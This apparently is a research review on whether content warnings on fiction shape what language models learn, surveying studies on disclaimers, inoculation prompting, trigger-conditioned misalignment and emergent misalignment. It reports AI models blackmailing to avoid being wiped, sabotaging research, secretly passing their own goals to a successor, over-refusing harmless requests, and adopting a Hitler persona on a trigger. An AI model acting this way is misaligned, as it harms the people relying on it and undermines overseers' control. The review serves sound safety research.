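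Commentary has the strongest evidence, because two studies found that it produced a better finished assistant than the same post-training alone. A marker before the text greatly reduced toxic output, but only in small models without assistant training, and only when the marker was present. The tag has the least evidence of its own, because many other things changed along with it.

An ordinary AO3 note appears before the story, so the evidence for commentary doesn't directly show that keeping such notes would help. Moving the note to the end, or repeating it there, would be easy to test.

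None of these experiments put a plain-language warning above an otherwise unchanged text. SafeLM's rewritten documents contained warnings, but the rewriting also changed the text, and the reflections came partway through the text.

### Novels and larger models

The results should carry over best to fiction that resembles the harmful web pages in these studies. A classifier that can detect a graphic description of torture on a website can probably detect one in a thriller. A model could then learn to associate such scenes with a label, or to detect when it is writing such a scene. There is much less reason to expect the results to carry over to fiction with a calm narrator whose cruelty becomes clear only from the whole story.

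Length is a further obstacle. Minder and colleagues cut annotated documents off at 1,920 tokens, so a novel would end within its first chapter or two, and even a 3,000-word piece of fan fiction would lose its second half. Daniel doesn't lock the front door until the last line, which a cutoff like this could remove. Each of Li and colleagues' verdicts covered about 100 words, too few for a reader to connect the bank card, the car keys and the silent sister.

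Novels also make it harder to decide what the label should discourage. These researchers wanted models to refuse harmful requests, but a model that refuses to write Daniel has lost a skill that a novelist may need. SafeLM shows some of this excessive refusal. In tests by Minder and colleagues, it refused 33.2% of harmless requests that merely sounded sensitive, compared with 13.6% to 17.2% for their own variants. SafeLM's developers had found no such problem on a different test. None of the studies tested whether their models could still write a convincing villain.

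The evidence on model size is mixed. Li and colleagues found that pretraining verdicts helped at every size from 135 million to four billion parameters. But models given verdicts only in post-training improved quickly with size at recognising unsafe text, which suggests larger models need fewer labelled examples. Minder and colleagues found that the advantage on moral dilemmas was 2 points in the smaller model and 18 in the larger one. However, the larger model had also trained on five times as much text, and two sizes are too few to establish a trend.

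SafeLM and the two later projects used example conversations for post-training, whereas leading developers also use large amounts of reinforcement learning, in which the model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. Reinforcement learning could erase the effects of pretraining labels or, if it rewarded the same values, strengthen them. Some effects may fade easily. When Minder and colleagues trained their models further on chemistry texts, all of them became much easier to trick, though those with early reflections still did better than the others on moral choices.

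A larger model would probably also be better at detecting what Daniel is doing without help, which would make his tags less necessary and automatic commentary on his story more accurate. But in the tender romance, the only sign of the author's disapproval is in the note. Without the note, a language model could add its own judgment to the text but couldn't recover the author's.

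## Whether models heed a disclaimer while learning from the text

Keeping the author's note above Daniel's story is useful only if the note changes what the model learns from the story. A model can understand such a note perfectly well and still learn from the text below it as if the note weren't there. When a finished model reads a note in its prompt, its parameters stay fixed and the note only shifts its predictions. During training, the parameters themselves change:

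new parameters = old parameters + learning rate × gradient of log p(story | note)

The gradient is the direction of change that raises the story's probability fastest, and the learning rate sets the size of the step. The note affects the gradient, but nothing in the formula limits the step's effect to text with notes, which is the worry behind absorption. Several groups have tested when the effect is limited to such text anyway, mostly using false facts or bad answers from an assistant.

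### False facts under a disclaimer

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, studied how firmly a model can come to believe something false. Their main method was synthetic document finetuning. To teach a model the claim that bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F (the usual temperature is 350°F), they started with a description of a world in which it was true. They had a language model write thousands of news articles, textbook passages and other documents set in that world. They then finetuned the assistant model Llama 3.3 70B on 40,000 of these documents and 40,000 ordinary web pages.

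They did this separately for 24 false claims, ranging from the plausible (a golfer turned down a move to a rival league) to the egregious (gravity follows an inverse cube law). They tested belief in the baking claim partly by asking the model for code to run a smart oven. They also warned the model that someone had just trained it on a falsehood and told it to reason from first principles. Most of the beliefs persisted, though the egregious ones were more fragile. When the researchers instead asked an ordinary model to pretend that a claim was true, it dropped the claim once they told it to scrutinise its reasoning.

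The researchers then put disclaimers at the top of every training document. One identified the document as synthetic and meant to instil a false belief. A longer one also summarised the false account and pointed out its errors. A third called it a fake document from "Makebelievistan". The disclaimers weakened belief in the egregious claims but hardly affected belief in the plausible ones. The models mostly didn't act on the disclaimers while learning, even though they easily spotted them and recognised the documents as false when asked whether the documents were trustworthy.

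Better reading comprehension may not fix this. Across several model families, ranging from 1 to 72 billion parameters, larger models believed claims implanted without disclaimers at least as strongly as smaller ones did.

A marker can still have some effect. In the standard recipe, every synthetic document began with the same meaningless tag, which the model received as input but was not trained to predict. Together with the ordinary web pages, the tag made the model less likely to bring up its false belief in unrelated conversations, but the belief stayed about as strong. Tags on fiction might similarly keep the model from bringing up stories like Daniel's in unrelated conversations, without changing what it treats as a sensible precaution in a marriage.

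### Instructions to pretend

One kind of framing did prevent belief. Slocum and colleagues trained the model on conversations that began with a system prompt (instructions that a developer places before a chat). The prompt listed the false claims, labeled them as false, and told the model to pretend they were true. When the researchers removed the prompt after training, the model no longer believed any of the claims, including the plausible ones.

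Neither the chat format nor the instruction to pretend is enough to explain this on its own. Ordinary disclaimers in chats again weakened belief only in the egregious claims. Putting the instruction to pretend at the top of documents prevented belief in the egregious claims. It also substantially reduced belief in the other claims on one test, in which the model compared the true and false accounts side by side, but some belief remained.

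Based on how the models behaved, Slocum and colleagues hypothesise that an instruction to pretend makes the model adopt a role-playing persona, which "absorbs" the training update and leaves the model's usual truthful character unchanged. Another possible explanation is that the system prompt contained the false account, so the model could copy its answers from there and had little to learn. However, the longer disclaimer also summarised the false account and had much less effect, which counts against this explanation.

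If the persona hypothesis is right, Daniel's narration might provide some protection even without a label. The synthetic documents imitated news reports and textbooks, whose writers normally mean what they say. Daniel is plainly a character, so training on his narration might mostly change how the model represents him. But during pretraining the model has no settled truthful assistant persona, so it is unclear what would be protected. A romance told by a sympathetic third-person narrator would also lack an obvious character to whom the model could attribute the author's apparent approval.

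### Labels with a track record

A disclaimer might work better if a model had learned from experience to take it seriously. Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*. They gave about 4,000 famous people made-up aliases and finetuned a 2.8-billion-parameter model in two stages.

In the first stage, the model trained on definitions such as "xyz is Cleopatra" and, in separate examples, on questions and answers about xyz. Each definition began with one of two tags, both random strings of letters. Definitions with one tag always agreed with the answers, and definitions with the other never did. For example, if a definition with the first tag identified xyz as Cleopatra, then xyz was a queen in the answers.

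In the second stage, the researchers trained the model only on definitions of new aliases, some with each tag, and then tested it on questions about those aliases. The model learned more from definitions with the reliable tag, even though the new definitions were equally accurate under both tags. Since the tags were random strings, only the model's earlier training could explain the difference, which was small but persisted across 20 runs.

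The result depended heavily on how reliable the tags were in the first stage. When each tag was right half the time, the model treated them the same. When the tags were 95% reliable, the model relied more on the tag than on whether a definition fitted the other evidence. The effect became noticeable in models with about a billion parameters and grew with model size.

Krasheninnikov and colleagues explored gradient alignment as one possible explanation. After the first stage, training on a definition with the reliable tag changed the parameters in much the same direction as training on the matching questions would have. The two directions were less alike with the unreliable tag, so similar sentences helped the model more when they carried the reliable one. The researchers measured this difference but could not establish what caused it.

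Slocum and colleagues knew of this work and tested whether their model learned more readily from some sources than others. They rewrote the false documents to cite well-known institutions, invented ones or none, and found no strong effect on belief. The two results are compatible because all the synthetic documents agreed with one another, and nothing else in the finetuning data showed that one kind of source was wrong more often. The data also gave no evidence of how reliable the disclaimers were.

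During pretraining, a model could learn how much text labelled as fiction helps it predict other text. Most events in novels don't help it predict encyclopaedia articles, so a consistent "fiction" label would come to mark text of limited use elsewhere. For Daniel's conduct, advice columns would serve the same purpose as the questions about xyz. They condemn taking a wife's car keys, and a model that often read excuses for this under the tag "domestic abuse" and criticism of it everywhere else might learn to give the excuses less weight. Missing and mistaken tags on AO3 would weaken the effect, as unreliable tags did in the experiment. Nobody has tested this on similar text.

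### Tying a belief to a tag

In *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?* (November 2026), Sutradhar and Roger set out to train a single model to believe any claim placed in a special "facts" tag in its prompt. They finetuned Qwen3-8B on synthetic documents about many false claims, with each document preceded by its own claim inside the tag. They also included ordinary conversations without the tag to preserve the model's normal behaviour.

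The researchers counted how often the model acted on a new false claim without mentioning the tag as its source. On simple questions, the original model did so 9% of the time. The rate rose to 65% after training on 100 claims and 86% after training on 10,000. Models can therefore learn a general rule for how to treat claims with a particular tag, and training on many different examples strengthens that rule.

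The learning rate determined whether the model believed the false claims only when the tag was present. Sutradhar and Roger compared three rates, and all produced the same level of belief with the tag. At the lowest rate, the model still gave its original answers when the tag was absent, but at two and four times that rate, it believed the false claims without the tag as well. So two developers could train on the same labelled stories at different learning rates, and only one of their models might confine Daniel's conduct to labelled text.

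The model also kept most of its ability to distinguish real things from fictional ones such as Hogwarts, while models trained on a single false claim without the tag lost much of it. This is encouraging for labelled fiction. However, the "facts" tag contained the whole claim, whereas "domestic abuse" reveals very little of what Daniel says. The tag was also meant to make the model believe the text, and a content warning would have to do the reverse.

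### Asking for the bad behaviour in training

Inoculation prompting comes closer to Daniel's case because it concerns how a model behaves. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, finetuned GPT-4.1 on maths answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. Without an added instruction, the model learned to do both. When the researchers began every training example with "You always speak in Spanish" and removed that line for testing, the model often wrote in capitals but almost never in Spanish.

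The same technique reduced emergent misalignment, in which training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, can make it misbehave much more widely. Adding "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training examples nearly eliminated the wider misbehaviour, although the model still learned to write insecure code. An irrelevant prompt didn't work, and neither did one that closely resembled an effective prompt but didn't mention errors in the code.

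Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in a separate paper also called *Inoculation Prompting*, tested the method on 24,000 persuasive but toxic Reddit replies. Four of the five instructions made the model less abusive than a comparison model that received a safety instruction only at test time. "Write a very mean and disrespectful response" worked better than the milder "Write a harassing response". In general, the more strongly an instruction brought out the bad behaviour before training, the better it protected against that behaviour afterwards, with correlations from 0.57 to 0.90 across four settings.

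Tan and colleagues favour the explanation that the prompt makes the behaviour less surprising, so training has less to change. This is consistent with the loss function. If a model gives the correct next token a probability of p, a training step raises that token's score in proportion to 1 − p. Suppose the tags above Daniel's story raise the probability of a word in his first excuse from 5% to 40%. Then 1 − p falls from 0.95 to 0.60. By the third page, the model may give such words a probability of 60% with or without the tags, so 1 − p is 0.40 either way. If so, a warning at the top would mainly reduce what the model learns from the opening.

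Training can also give a label this effect. Tan and colleagues first taught a smaller model that a character called Bob speaks Spanish and one called Alice writes in capitals. "You are Bob" was then about as effective as the explicit instruction at keeping the model from learning to speak Spanish, but "You are Alice" was less effective at keeping it from learning to write in capitals.

O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, tried this on a larger scale with a label that had no previous meaning. They trained a 120-billion-parameter base model on 300 million tokens of synthetic documents about AI systems that misbehave in a special "quarantine" mode and behave well outside it. Many of the documents included commentary. In one, an assistant plays down a man's jaw pain and heavy left arm, and a researcher notes that these could be signs of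 a heart attack and that the assistant would normally send him to a doctor.

The researchers then trained the model on risky advice under the quarantine label and tested it without the label. It gave risky advice 21% of the time, compared with 49% for a model that had the same label in its training prompts but was not trained on the documents explaining it. Misbehaviour on other tests fell from 41% to 17%. The label therefore worked only after the model had learned its meaning from other text.

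This experiment comes closest to restoring an author's note, since the commentary states what is wrong with the conduct and where it belongs. Some of its findings are discouraging. Ordinary inoculation prompting prevented risky advice better, the results did not carry over reliably to models with 30 billion and 550 billion parameters, and prompts similar to the training prompts brought back some of the misbehaviour.

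### Behaviour that returns with the right cue

Dubiński and colleagues use the term "conditional misalignment" for misbehaviour that needs a cue from the training data. In one test, they trained models on a dataset in which users ask for insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a class. The requests vary in their reasons and wording, much as authors' notes do. After this training, GPT-4.1 gave almost no misaligned answers to standard questions. When the researchers presented the same questions as preparation for a class, 7.1% of its answers were misaligned, including one in which it wrote that women belong in the kitchen. GPT-4o showed hardly any effect.

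Another experiment used answers that matched Adolf Hitler's biography, such as naming Wagner as a favourite composer. GPT-4.1 trained on these answers without inoculation called itself Hitler in 31% of replies to prompts in the dataset's unusual format. The researchers then added an inoculation prompt, "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character", to the training examples. Most of the resulting models called themselves Hitler nearly every time the same line appeared in a test prompt, and rarely or never when it was absent. They also did so in a substantial share of replies when given the opposite instruction, "Never adopt any unexpected characters". Models trained with a differently worded inoculation prompt called themselves Hitler only when given instructions very close to it.

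Authors' notes might likewise become cues for the conduct they condemn. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) found that prompts are better at bringing back the behaviour when they put the model in an internal state closer to the one the inoculation prompt produces. Researchers could look for cues in authors' notes the same way, by comparing the internal state that the boyfriend's message produces with the one produced by the tags on stories like Daniel's.

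Conditional misalignment was weaker when models trained on answers they had written themselves. In a test with deliberately wrong trivia answers, models given the exact inoculation prompt produced misaligned answers 11.6% of the time if they had trained on their own answers, and 21.6% if they had trained on another model's. Fiction written by people is closer to the second case, since the model being trained didn't write it. Dubiński and colleagues also found less misbehaviour when the training data included reasoning that explained why an answer was wrong on purpose. An author's note that explains Daniel might similarly work better than a bare tag, though even empty reasoning markers produced much of the improvement.

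Inoculation can still be worthwhile. Dubiński and colleagues note that Anthropic reported that the method cut emergent misalignment by 75 to 90% in reinforcement learning, and that the company has begun using it to train its Claude models.

### Which kind of framing a content warning resembles

| Framing | Effect in experiments | How a content warning is similar | How it differs |
|---|---|---|---|
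| Disclaimer | Weakened mainly far-fetched claims | An author's note rejects Daniel's view of himself | It doesn't deny that the events in the story happened |
| Instruction to pretend | Blocked false beliefs in chats and weakened them in documents | A fiction label signals make-believe | It doesn't ask the model to play anyone |
| Tag with a track record | Slightly changed how much the model learned | AO3's standard tags recur across many stories | Many are missing or wrong |
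| Inoculation prompt | Reduced bad behaviour by default but left triggers | Tags name the conduct to come | They describe a story and don't tell an assistant to misbehave |

A tag such as "domestic abuse" seems closest to an inoculation prompt, because it makes Daniel's behaviour easier to predict. The note does this too, and also expresses disapproval. Based on the evidence from inoculation, though, the protection may come from naming the behaviour, and the disapproval may add little. If so, a tag that only named the genre, such as "psychological horror", would protect less than one that described what Daniel does.

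Small changes in wording may also matter. Wichers and colleagues trained a model on conversations in which it praised users for correct solutions to maths problems, which also taught it to agree with users who were wrong. Adding the instruction "Behave as if the above solution is correct" during training made the model less likely to do this, but "Respond as if the above solution is correct" was much less effective. Thousands of authors writing notes in their own words would produce both effective and ineffective inoculation prompts without knowing it.

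Researchers could get a first indication with little compute by using the heuristic of Wichers and colleagues. They would give an existing base model the opening of Daniel's story with and without its tags and compare the probabilities it assigns to his excuses. If the tags made no difference, they would probably not inoculate the model.

### From facts to norms

Slocum and colleagues tested only isolated factual beliefs and leave normative beliefs as an open question. Disclaimers helped with claims that contradicted what the model already knew well, but helped less with plausible claims. If norms behave like facts, a disclaimer would help with a story whose narrator defends torture, because the model has seen plenty of other text that contradicts him. It would help less with stories like Daniel's, which most need a warning, because the idea that a worried husband may look after his wife's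 car keys is more like the plausible claims.

The comparison may not hold, because the synthetic documents asserted one claim thousands of times with no dissent, while stories about controlling husbands differ in what they imply about such men. Stories also don't usually assert a norm outright. A model can accept that Daniel took the keys, and that he thinks he was right, without contradicting the author's note, whereas a document that asserts a false fact and the disclaimer attached to it can't both be correct.

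Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026), in *Knowingly Wrong*, found a link between what a model believes and how it behaves. They finetuned Qwen3.6-27B on false versions of 12 recent news events, using two sets of answers for each. For one set, they instructed a model to assert the false version and never admit it was false. For the other, they described a world in which the false version was true. Training on the second set led to deeper belief and, for 11 of the 12 events, less misalignment on unrelated questions. The researchers suspect that a model misbehaves because it asserts things it doesn't believe.

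That complicates the idea that a good label stops a model from believing the text. If the suspicion is correct, a model that learned to repeat stories while rejecting them could end up worse than one that believed them. But the model in this experiment gave the false answers itself, as an assistant, whereas a model that predicts Daniel's next sentence isn't asserting anything itself.

Villegas-Suarez and colleagues also used a form of stripping, removing the instructions before training so that the model saw only the answers each had produced. A simple word-counting classifier could still tell the two sets of answers apart, and training on them still had different effects. Two safety filters flagged almost nothing in either set. An author's attitude to Daniel could leave similar traces in the prose, such as the silent sister and the locked door, and a model might learn from those traces even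 after a program has deleted the note.

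## Whether wrongdoing in stories carries over to an assistant's conduct

Putting the tags back on Daniel's story can improve an assistant's advice only if the story was making that advice worse, and it is far from obvious that it was. Pretraining text contains thousands of fictional murders, yet assistants don't advise people to commit murder. The best evidence that stories can affect default conduct comes from text about AI, since an assistant is an AI and may treat such text as a description of how it behaves.

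### Pretraining on accounts of good and bad AIs

The largest controlled test is in *Alignment Pretraining*. Tice and colleagues trained four models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on about 550 billion tokens of mostly web text. The models differed only in their training text about AI. The researchers trained one on ordinary text and another on the same text with documents about AI replaced by other text from the same collection. For the remaining two, they added about 1% synthetic documents to the ordinary text, showing AIs behaving badly in one case and well in the other.

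The researchers then gave the models 4,174 scenarios, each with an acceptable option and a tempting bad one. In one, an AI designing its successor can either give it the developers' goals or secretly give it the AI's own goals. For 2,671 of the scenarios, the synthetic documents described AIs in similar situations, with thousands of documents per scenario. The other 1,503 had no matching documents, so the researchers used them to test whether any effect spread to situations the documents didn't cover.

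| Text about AI in pretraining | Bad choices, matched questions | Bad choices, other questions | Matched questions after post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary amount | 45% | 40% | 35% |
| Filtered out | 31% | 22% | 31% |
| Bad AIs added | 51% | 40% | 27% |
| Good AIs added | 9% | 6% | 13% |

Filtering lowered the rate from 45% to 31%, so something in ordinary web text was apparently leading the model to predict bad conduct from AIs. But the filter did not separate fiction from nonfiction. It removed any document that mentioned HAL 9000, Skynet, OpenAI or large language models, and any that contained both a word like "robot" and a word like "dangerous". The removed documents made up 9.3% of the pretraining data and included a news report about a panel on military ethics. It is therefore unclear how much of the 14-point drop, if any, came from removing science fiction. The synthetic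 documents were also mixed, with science fiction passages and film plots alongside research papers and news articles.

Adding documents about good AIs had a large effect that spread to the other questions, while adding documents about bad AIs had a small effect that did not. The documents about good AIs often described an AI that considered the bad option and explained why it chose the other one. In that respect, they resemble Daniel's story with the author's note more than a story in which nobody does anything wrong.

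All four models then went through the same post-training. The gap between the ordinary and filtered models shrank to 4 points, although it was about 10 when the prompt began by telling the model that it was an AI assistant. The model trained on added documents about bad AIs ended up better than the ordinary one, much as the forum-data model did in the 4chan experiment. This reversal depended on when the documents were added. When the researchers instead added them only in the last 1% of base training, the model made the bad choice 74% of the time before post-training and 46% afterwards. Fiction scattered through pretraining is more like the first case than these late additions, though a developer who saved good novels for the end of training would be closer to the latter.

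Tice and colleagues trained each model only once, so some of the smaller differences may be chance.

The researchers also tried using only stories. In the last tenth of base training, they added public-domain fiction rewritten to include a kind AI, such as a version of *Huckleberry Finn* in which Huck has a steadfast AI companion. Another set of 28,872 stories featured a virtuous being known only by a made-up token. Both sets helped much less than the article-like documents. They suggest this is because most of a story's text is plot and scenery, and because the articles were much closer to the test questions.

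The same dilution could limit the harm from a long novel in which a husband takes his wife's keys in chapter nine. Daniel's story would be less diluted because it is short and contains little besides his excuses.

### Blackmail and science fiction

Anthropic has gone further and blamed fiction for one kind of misconduct, blackmail. The company tested its Claude 4 models in an invented scenario where a man is about to wipe an AI system and company emails reveal that he is having an affair. The models sometimes threatened to expose him. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) considered whether post-training had accidentally rewarded such behaviour. They concluded that the main problem was a gap in the safety training. Nearly all of it had consisted of ordinary chats, so a model working alone with software tools fell back on what it had learned in pretraining about how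 AIs behave. They write that it "most likely" learned this from science fiction.

Their evidence for the fallback comes from a related test in which an AI can sabotage cancer research. Claude Sonnet 4 behaved much better when the scenario called the AI Claude than when it used a randomly chosen name. That suggests safety training had attached good conduct to the Claude character in particular, and that the model's conduct under other names came from somewhere else.

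This doesn't show that the model learned blackmail from science fiction. News reports and researchers' warnings also describe scheming AIs. Kutasov and colleagues think the model treats the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story, and characters in such stories usually make use of compromising emails. The model might therefore have learned from thrillers about people to expect blackmail. Ars Technica's *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act "evil"* (2026) quotes a broader statement in which the company blames "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation", which would include a great deal of nonfiction.

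The effect of new stories is much better established, because the researchers measured it against a control. They trained a base model on 14 million tokens of synthetic stories about AIs that follow Claude's constitution, the principles Anthropic has set out for it, and then on ordinary chats. This model misbehaved significantly less than one trained without the stories in tests like the one with Kyle, even though the stories were not written to resemble those tests. A larger mixture of stories and documents about the constitution cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. In another comparison, adding about 12,000 stories to such documents reduced misbehaviour by a factor of 1.3 to 3. Many of these stories described how an AI handled criticism or a difficult conversation.

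These results show that stories can change an assistant's conduct, but they provide little evidence about what caused the misbehaviour. Kutasov and colleagues also reduced misbehaviour from 22% to about 3% or less with 3 million tokens of conversations in which an assistant advises people on ethical dilemmas. That doesn't mean a lack of such conversations caused the blackmail. To show that old science fiction was responsible, someone would have to remove it from pretraining and leave the news reports and research papers in place.

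The result also contrasts with the failure of the rewritten novels in *Alignment Pretraining*, which totaled 881 million tokens. Anthropic's models are presumably far more capable than the 6.9-billion-parameter model in that study, and Anthropic's stories concentrated on how the AI made decisions. Kutasov and colleagues are unsure which features of their stories mattered.

Kutasov and colleagues describe their stories as "clearly fictional", yet training on them affected the results of tests of the models' own conduct. Recognising a story as fiction is evidently not enough to stop it from influencing an assistant, so labels might not contain Daniel's conduct. However, those stories pushed in the same direction as safety training, while Daniel's pushes against it. When Anthropic continued with reinforcement learning on harmlessness, models that had first trained on constitution documents kept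 their advantage. Further training of this kind would be unlikely to support a bad influence in the same way.

### How bad advice turns into a bad character

Research on emergent misalignment offers an explanation of how wrongdoing might spread from text to conduct. Betley and colleagues discovered the effect in 2025 by finetuning GPT-4o on insecure code. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) reports the same effect after training on wrong advice about health, law and car maintenance. When asked for ten ways to make money quickly, a model trained on bad car advice began its list with robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme.

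Bad advice about brake pads does not imply anything about robbing a bank. Wang and colleagues' explanation, which is close to the persona selection model, is that bad car advice is more likely to come from a malicious or sarcastic character than from a helpful assistant. Finetuning on it therefore strengthens that kind of character, along with its other habits.

To look for such characters, the researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's internal activity into millions of components called features. Each feature tends to respond to a recognisable kind of text. They found the features that became more active after bad finetuning and tested them by steering, which means strengthening or weakening a feature while the model writes. Strengthening one feature made the original GPT-4o malicious, and weakening it suppressed the finetuned models' misbehaviour. The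 researchers called it the "toxic persona" feature because it responded strongly to quotations from morally questionable characters.

Several of the ten most influential features involved fiction. One responded to conflict in fan fiction and another to sarcasm by fictional characters. A third responded to stories that play down the importance of their events, as Daniel does when he says only that his wife has become clumsy. This feature became more active in models trained on subtly wrong advice. But the web passages that most strongly activated the toxic persona feature included real speech, such as captured German airmen laughing about the houses they had fired on. Fiction is evidently part of the material from which a model learns a bad character, but nobody has measured how much it contributes.

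Su, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models*, tested whether the speaker's character matters more than errors in the answers. They finetuned two smaller models on answers to the same user questions about health, careers and cars, using either incorrect answers or answers written in an evil character. Training on the evil character produced far more malicious behaviour on other questions, while training on incorrect advice produced almost none. The evil-character models also kept their scores on a general knowledge test, so they had not simply become less capable. The comparison doesn't fully isolate character, because an evil character also recommends worse things. But if character is what spreads, a story with no crime in it could matter more than a violent one when someone like Daniel reveals what kind of man he is in nearly every sentence.

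Su and colleagues also showed that a marker can limit when a model adopts a bad character. They trained models on 500 questions that began with a trigger phrase and had malicious answers, and on the same 500 questions without the phrase and with good answers. The models then adopted the malicious character mainly when the phrase was present. This is a nearly ideal case for labels because, unlike in real fiction, each question had a matching version that differed only in the phrase.

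Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) dispute the explanation in terms of characters. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, they argue that misbehaviour spreads more to questions that resemble the training questions. Before finetuning, they measured how close a model's internal representation of each test question was to the average for the training questions. The closer it was, the more evil the answer tended to be after finetuning, with an average correlation of −0.73 between distance and evil across twelve combinations of model and dataset. Instructing a model to be evil did not produce this pattern, so they reject the idea that finetuning switches the whole model to an evil persona.

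The two accounts predict much the same thing for the boyfriend who would rather his girlfriend stayed home. His message resembles a Daniel story, so it is close to the bad text and also likely to bring out the bad character. The accounts differ about a user who asks for help with a tax form. That user might also notice something unpleasant if training strengthens a character, but not if the effect depends on similarity to the stories. A study of labels should therefore test requests unlike the stories as well as domestic ones.

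*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) proposes that bad finetuning also damages a model's ability to keep its characters distinct. If so, the Assistant might pick up a villain's traits without fully becoming the villain.

### Tracing bad characters to the web

If finetuning only strengthens characters that already exist, the text that created them should be in the pretraining data. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) searched for that text in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*. They first finetuned four open models, with 7 to 27 billion parameters, on subtly harmful medical, legal and security advice. Between 17% and 35% of the models' answers to open-ended questions were then misaligned. The researchers identified features that had grown stronger and used them to steer the original models. Steering Gemma 3, the largest of the four, with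 one of these features made 62% of its answers misaligned without any harmful finetuning.

They then ran a million web documents through the models and ranked them by how strongly they activated each of 23 such features. Some of the top documents involved fictional villains or dark role-play. Others concerned domination and coercive control, including first-person accounts of abuse and reports by vigilantes who presented the harm they did as self-defence. Another group had no common subject but shared an ironic or mocking tone. Many of the documents were blogs and opinion pieces, and others were fan-site pages about fictional characters.

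Daniel would fit in this collection, but so would some of the text that condemns him. A fan-site page usually makes clear that its subject is a villain. If such pages activate these features strongly, explicit condemnation does not prevent this. That would be some evidence for absorption, although a feature's activation shows only that the model has recognised a kind of character, which is different from adopting it.

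The researchers tested the documents' effect by training models on them. For three of the features, they selected highly ranked documents that a language model also classified as misaligned, and had another model write a question that each document could answer. They kept the best 1,000 pairs and made two versions. In one, GPT-4o-mini removed leftover web page text but kept the human author's content and tone. In the other, it used the document only as inspiration for a new question and answer. The table gives results for two models trained at the same learning rate. Incoherent answers do not count as misaligned.

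| Finetuning data | Gemma 2, misaligned answers | Gemma 3, misaligned answers |
|---|---|---|
| Human-written documents, cleaned up | 2.3% (73% incoherent) | 4.6% (32% incoherent) |
| New pairs inspired by the same documents | 6.3% (16% incoherent) | 10.4% (10% incoherent) |
| New pairs inspired by random documents | 3.8% | 4.0% |

The human-written documents mostly made the models ramble. Lower learning rates kept the answers more coherent, but then hardly any were misaligned. The highest misalignment rate from human-written text in any model was the 4.6% in the table. The new pairs caused clearer misbehaviour, including when the researchers trained one model on pairs inspired by documents they had found with the other. Content still mattered, since across models and learning rates, the odds of a misaligned answer were about 2.3 times as high with pairs based on the selected documents as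 with pairs based on random web pages.

Wang and colleagues had reached a similar result when they finetuned GPT-4o on insecure code and wrong maths answers written by people. Misaligned answers appeared only as the model became incoherent, and they fell below 1% when the researchers counted only coherent versions of the model. The toxic persona feature was also not very active in these models.

Vetter and colleagues suggest that finetuning ties a character from pretraining to the assistant's role, and that synthetic question-and-answer pairs are an efficient way to point to that character. A villainous answer to a question shows the assistant speaking as a villain, while a web page about a villain shows only what a villain says. Where the text appears can't be the whole explanation, because the researchers also put the human-written documents in the assistant's replies, though those replies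 still read like web pages. The synthetic pairs read like answers, but they also had a language model's phrasing, and the experiment could not separate the effects of the two.

Work by Li, Dai and colleagues suggests that format accounts for at least part of the difference. Misalignment fell by an average of 52.5% when they rewrote bad medical advice as computer code, or insecure code as advice, while keeping the content the same.

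None of this shows that reading about villains in pretraining is harmless. Giving a finished assistant a thousand documents is a poor substitute for spreading millions through pretraining, which is where Vetter and colleagues say the villains come from. They could not afford to test that explanation by adding or removing such documents during pretraining. Because the models' actual training data is secret, they searched a public sample of web pages instead, and a document that strongly activates a feature may not have helped to create it.

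### Where missing labels would do the most damage

Removing the tags from Daniel's story leaves him a character in a story and doesn't put him in the assistant's role. If misconduct spreads mainly when the assistant speaks in a bad character's voice, removing the tags from an ordinary novel should have little effect on the assistant's default conduct, because the novel still looks nothing like a conversation with a user.

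Some fiction does look like a question followed by advice. Daniel's author could have told the same story as a post on an invented relationship forum, where another husband asks how to stop his wife driving to her sister's and Daniel recommends keeping the keys in a jacket pocket. The tags "psychological horror" and "unreliable narrator" would make it plain that this is fiction, but without them the story would read as subtly harmful advice, much like the data that causes emergent misalignment. Satirical advice columns and stories told through chat messages carry the same risk. One of Wang and colleagues' ten features responds to long passages of sarcastically bad advice, so models learn something distinctive from such writing.

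Some evidence also suggests that recognising a joke changes what a model learns from it. Wang and colleagues compared models trained on cartoonishly wrong advice, such as never seeing a doctor, with models trained on subtly wrong advice. The cartoonish advice led to slightly less misalignment, more absurd answers and more activity in the feature for sarcasm in fiction. The models seem partly to have learned to be silly instead of malicious. Labelling subtle satire could have the same effect as exaggeration does in obvious satire. This would be consistent with inoculation prompting, where an instruction that accounts for bad behaviour keeps it from spreading.

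The forum story would be an easy way to test for an effect of framing. Researchers could finetune one model on a few thousand fictional advice posts with their labels and another on the same posts without them, then compare the models' advice. Finding no difference would also be informative, because conventional novels should have even less influence.

Judging by other pretraining measures, labels in pretraining would not protect an assistant against later finetuning on harmful data. Tice and colleagues finetuned all four of their models on harmful medical, financial and sports advice. All four became broadly misaligned, and the one pretrained on text about well-behaved AIs did no better overall than the others.

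### From fictional machines to fictional husbands

Stories about AI can affect an assistant's conduct more directly than stories about people, because developers tell the assistant that it is an AI. Several of the results above depended on how the prompt identified the model. Claude Sonnet 4 behaved better under its own name, and the effect of filtering more than doubled when the prompt mentioned an AI assistant. The stories about the being with the made-up token seemed to help when the prompt identified the model as that being. Developers don't tell an assistant that it is a human character like Daniel, so the figures from *Alignment Pretraining* are probably too high to use as estimates for stories about human cruelty.

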